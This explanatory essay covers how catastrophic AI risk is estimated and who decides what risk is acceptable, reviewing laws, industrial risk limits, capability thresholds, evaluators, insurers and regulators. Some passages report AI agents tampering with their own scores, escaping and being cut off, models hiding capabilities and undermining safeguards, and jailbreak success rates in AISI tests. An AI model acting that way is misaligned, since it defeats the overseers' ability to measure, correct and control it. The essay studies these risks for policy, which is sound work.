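Assessors are less able to estimate how likely a catastrophic cyberattack is, because it would be far larger than any on record. A report listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page considers an attack on the American power grid that cuts off about 100 million people for a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. Assessors can study whether each step of such an attack is possible, but the frequency of small attacks is a poor guide to the frequency of one that size.

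The risk of biological misuse is even harder to estimate than that of cyber misuse. Experiments can measure how much AI helps with harmless versions of individual tasks, but there have been very few biological attacks from which to estimate how often people would attempt one. SaferAI has started to apply its method to biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, but has not published estimates comparable to its cyber figures.

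SaferAI's method does not work for loss of control. It starts from the present rate of an attack and multiplies it by an estimate of how much AI would raise it. The present rate of AI takeovers is zero, so the result would always be zero. SaferAI's researchers say they are taking a very different and more qualitative approach to this risk.

Assessors can still measure parts of the risk of an AI takeover, such as how often agents tamper with their own scores or how long staff take to cut off an escaped agent. Such tests bear on Carlsmith's fourth premise, that some systems in use will seek power, and a little on the fifth, that people will fail to stop them. They don't show whether a far more capable system would behave the same way. An assessor who had to give a single probability of takeover today would have to rely mostly on personal judgment about that, as Carlsmith did in 2021.

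## Who requires such assessments now, and who decides what risk is acceptable?

Governments have begun to require risk assessments of frontier AI while the methods are still crude. Most of the rules require developers to assess the risk of a catastrophe but don't set an acceptable level of risk, so developers usually set it themselves.

### What the rules demand

| Instrument | Force | Main demand |
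|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Law; companies may follow the Code or comply in another way | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise assessments of catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours |
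| Illinois' SB 315 | State legislation | Audits from 2028 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Voluntary | Define "intolerable" risk and stay below it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside auditors |

The EU's Code of Practice goes into the most detail about the assessment itself. Companies that sign it must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, they must build scenarios using risk modelling that is at least "state of the art", then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code does not name a qualifying method, and it allows estimates in words as well as numbers. One company could therefore multiply six personal judgments, as Carlsmith did, another could pay for panels of experts, and both could call their work state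 of the art.

Each company also writes and must justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission rejects a company's criteria, it will in effect be deciding what risk is acceptable without a published figure to base that decision on.

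California defines the harm more exactly. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says he and his colleagues used the same thresholds to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack because they appear in some frontier AI laws. But SB 53 doesn't set a probability at which a risk becomes "material", so developers have to judge whether a 1 in 100 or 1 in a million chance of such an incident per year qualifies.

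SB 53 also requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to promise little, although staff and customers may notice if they do. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the state later replaced much of it with text close to California's. The audits in Illinois could show whether a company kept its promises, but auditors will find it much harder to judge whether it promised enough.

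In Seoul, 16 companies made what looks like the strongest commitment. They promised to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. But the companies choose the thresholds themselves, and nobody can enforce the promise.

The US government tests some models itself. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to share their most advanced models with officials up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the testing framework was confidential, and that neither the government nor the developers had to publish the results or say whether a company had taken part. Semafor's *View* argues that officials have little to hide, because nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe, and that the tests mainly give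 the government early notice of what is coming. But secrecy stops outsiders from learning how much risk officials have been willing to accept.

Amodei's November plan would put much more of this into federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and that the government could block models it judged unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor.

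Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan had a cool reception outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright. Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but thinks the right choices can make them very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lawmakers who agreed with Amodei would still have to decide how small the risks must be to be acceptable.

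### The Commons committee

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report of 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and closing several of the others depends on having one. The MPs want independent checks of companies' safety claims, safety evidence before release, and a power to halt deployment, but an official can't tell whether the evidence is good enough without knowing what it has to prove.

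Developers told a House of Commons select committee that they would not release unsafe models. The MPs found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Two companies could therefore give the same assurance in good faith about models that carry very different risks.

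The MPs on the committee propose that ministers decide what risks society should accept, because ministers answer to Parliament. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The MPs also want the public and companies to know who set each limit and on what evidence, how to challenge it, and who acts when somebody breaches it.

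This arrangement suits the decision, because engineers can estimate how often a safeguard fails but have no special authority to decide how many deaths the benefits of AI are worth. However, ministers have interests too. The committee calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and a government hoping for that growth may be tempted to set a loose limit. The right to challenge a limit would help only if ministers had to publish their reasons.

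British ministers also have limited power over AI developed abroad. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, so Britain could keep a model off its own market but could not stop those companies from training it. It could do even less about an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and copy. This is one reason the committee wants an international convention.

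Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out his four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and AI is kept from bad actors. Governments could accept all four and still disagree about how often a safeguard may fail. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion, and these could be more specific.

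### How other industries set a limit

Safety regulators elsewhere usually judge a risk by both the amount of harm and how often it is likely to occur. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. California's law uses almost the same number of casualties but sets no frequency.

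Even if a plant meets the British limit, its operator must keep reducing the risk until any further precaution would cost far more than the added safety is worth. The operator can largely stop looking for improvements only when the risk is very low. The limit is therefore the highest risk that regulators will tolerate, and they expect most plants to be well below it.

Many regulators demand a lower frequency for larger accidents. A Dutch guideline for chemical plants allows an accident that kills 10 or more people once in 100,000 years, and cuts the allowed frequency a hundredfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. If F is the allowed frequency per year and N the number of deaths, then:

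F = 1 / (1,000 × N²)

The table compares this with the British limit, extended so that the allowed frequency falls only in proportion to the number of deaths. That extension is an illustration, not British policy.

| Deaths, at least | British limit, extended | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |
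| 1 million | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 1 quadrillion a year |

Two neighbouring countries with long experience of chemical plants thus differ by a factor of 500 in the risk they accept of an accident that kills 50 people. The difference reflects a judgement about acceptable risk, not an arithmetic error. Under the Dutch guideline, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as much worse than 100 accidents with 10 deaths each, and someone has to decide whether that is right. For an accident that kills a million people, the guideline requires more safety than anyone could demonstrate, because the safety argument itself might contain an error.

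As with Price's aviation standard, somebody also has to choose what the limit applies to. Chemical regulators apply theirs to a single site. If 50 AI models each just met the British limit, there would be about a 1% chance every year that at least one of them caused an accident on that scale. A government that wanted to limit the total risk would have to divide a national limit among the developers and reduce each one's share whenever a new company entered the field.

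Price's 1 in 10 million and Kent's 1 in a quadrillion are possible limits on extinction risk, but no government has adopted either. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal from November 2026, would instead set hazard levels for AI, as regulators do for nuclear facilities. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by the harm an uncontrolled release could do. In the highest category the harm could be serious beyond the site, in the next it could spread across the site, and in the lowest it would stay close to the accident. Higher categories require a more thorough safety analysis.

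Hazard levels avoid much of the dispute over probability, because officials can classify a facility before they know how likely its safeguards are to fail. For AI, officials could require strict precautions for a model that might help to kill thousands without first agreeing whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. But while inspectors can weigh the plutonium in a building, they have to infer from tests what an AI model could do, and users may later discover abilities that the tests missed.

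### Capability thresholds

AI companies mostly set limits by capability rather than by level of risk. A capability threshold states what a model must be able to do before the company adds safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development as well.

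Testers can check whether a model solves a hard hacking problem much more easily than they can estimate how many people it will harm. However, two models that cross the same capability threshold can carry very different risks. Suppose a model would cause a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year if anyone could use it freely. If its developer's safeguards block 99% of the dangerous uses, the risk falls to about 1 in 100,000. If another developer releases an equally capable model with open weights, users can strip out the safeguards, and the risk rises back towards 1 in 1,000.

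OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it sets no threshold for that risk. Nobody can judge whether safeguards are sufficient without some idea of how much risk may remain, so choosing them still requires a decision about what risk is acceptable.

OpenAI also tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that it be measurable. At publication in April 2025, its framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It put several abilities that matter for loss of control, such as hiding what a model can do and undermining safeguards, in a separate group for further research. Setting limits only on what testers can measure makes sense, but it may leave the dangers that are hardest to measure without any limit.

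Koessler and Schuett, writing with Markus Anderljung in 2024, recommended using the two kinds of threshold together. A company would first state what risk it accepts, work out from that how capable a model may become, and then rely mainly on capability tests from day to day. In an invented example, a government accepts a 1 in 5,000 chance a year that criminals use a model to kill 50 people. Ten groups try each year, and the safeguards fail to stop 1% of them. If s is the chance that an attempt succeeds once it gets past the safeguards, then:

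10 × 0.01 × s = 1/5,000, so s = 1/500

The developer would have to add protection before the model could give such an attempt a 1 in 500 chance of succeeding. If the safeguards missed 10% of the groups, the limit would drop to 1 in 5,000, and a model that had passed might now fail. Most of these inputs would be rough guesses, but a company that published them would have to explain why it set its capability threshold where it did, which companies seldom do.

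In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object to companies setting such limits alone, because the risks fall on everyone. They want governments, academics and civil society to set and oversee the limits. They point out that models were already approaching the companies' own thresholds. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early warning level for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had added security measures for Claude Opus 4.

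### Developers as their own assessors

Someone has to check whether a model meets the risk limit, whoever sets it. The developer knows the model best and can test it throughout training. In October 2026 an OpenAI executive told the Commons committee that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough". He called this evidence that OpenAI was not racing to the bottom, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

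The decision shows that a developer can act on a bad result even when this seriously harms its own interests, but not how the company treats doubtful results, where commercial pressure matters most. Former employees told the committee that contracts and financial penalties can discourage staff from raising concerns. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* quotes Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, as saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

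OpenAI now supports mandatory rules with independent assessment. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that costly tests could favour rich companies. This renews the charge of regulatory capture, but it is little reason to let OpenAI assess itself.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with "employee-like access". Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar call on 4 December. Unlike outsiders who get a finished model for a few weeks, evaluators inside a company could read internal test results, talk to worried engineers and watch a model during training.

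But evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to offend it, and people who work in its offices for years tend to adopt its assumptions. Evaluators may also be unable to tell anyone what they find, as METR's researchers were after their weeks at Anthropic. A law could make evaluators less dependent on the company by letting a regulator choose and pay them, and could fix the secrecy problem by requiring them to report to that regulator.

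Security is another difficulty, because every extra person with deep access gives a spy one more target. According to the same Daily Sabah article, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the leading laboratories were at or just below level 3 of 5 on a RAND Corporation scale of protection against hackers. Evaluators would need the same vetting as staff, which takes time and reduces the number of people who can do the work.

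### Peer review

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant and grade how well its owners run it. The chief executives learn one another's grades, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers. The operators accepted this because they believed another accident at any plant could close all of them.

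AI companies have a similar interest in one another's conduct, since a disaster at one could bring harsh rules for the rest. Their staff also know more about frontier models than most officials do. But AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, whereas the owners of nuclear plants mostly sold electricity in separate regions and had little to lose by sharing good practice. INPO also keeps its grades from the public, so outsiders can't easily check them. It works alongside the NRC, which can shut a plant down. Without such a regulator, an AI version of INPO could reveal to companies that a rival was careless but have no way to stop that rival.

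### Insurers

Another proposal is to have insurers price the risk of AI disasters that haven't happened yet. Insurers have reason to estimate risk honestly, because they lose money if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. If an accident would cost $1 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the average loss is $1 million a year. The insurer would charge more than that to cover its costs and its uncertainty, and could offer a discount for better safeguards. A developer who thought the price was far too high could try to persuade the insurer with evidence.

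Insurance works best for moderate disasters. Suppose an accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year would do $1 trillion of damage, but the developer would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion. Society's average loss is $100 million a year, but the developer needs cover for only $10 million of that, because it can't lose more than $100 billion. The price of cover for human extinction wouldn't reflect the risk at all, because the insurer would never have to pay a claim.

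The worst nuclear accident would be too costly for the private market to insure. American law caps what the industry must pay for an accident at roughly $16 billion, from insurance and a shared fund, and leaves Congress to decide about anything beyond that. Private insurers have therefore never had to price the worst possible meltdown. As a partial remedy for AI, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests letting courts impose extra damages after a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. Companies would then pay something for risks they could never fully compensate, but courts would have to estimate how close the catastrophe had come, with as little data as any other assessor.

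Insurance also depends on who is liable. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that powerful developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. If that continued, a hospital or a small firm would pay the insurance premium for a model it could not make safer.

### Regulators

A regulator can demand information and stop a release, which none of the others can do alone. The Commons committee wants a regulator that could block deployment and pause dangerous training. It would keep this regulator separate from AISI. That may help AISI's researchers keep the cooperation they rely on, since companies are likely to be more open with testers who can't punish them.

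A lack of expertise is the main obstacle. AISI had roughly 100 employees when The Indian Express described it. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, around an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The tests are also immature. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that governments use different methods, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about the lack of a common standard.

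In one set of AISI's tests, 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful responses, meaning about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Every model failed some of the time, so a regulator would have to either ban them all or allow some failures. Better testing would measure the failure rate more accurately, but ministers or legislators would still have to decide how many failures to allow.

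The US Congress would probably have to override a presidential veto to create a regulator with the power to block AI models. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. An override takes 290 and 67 votes, so even if every Democrat voted in favor, they would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures that both parties may support, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress. Those reports would at least give future assessors more data.
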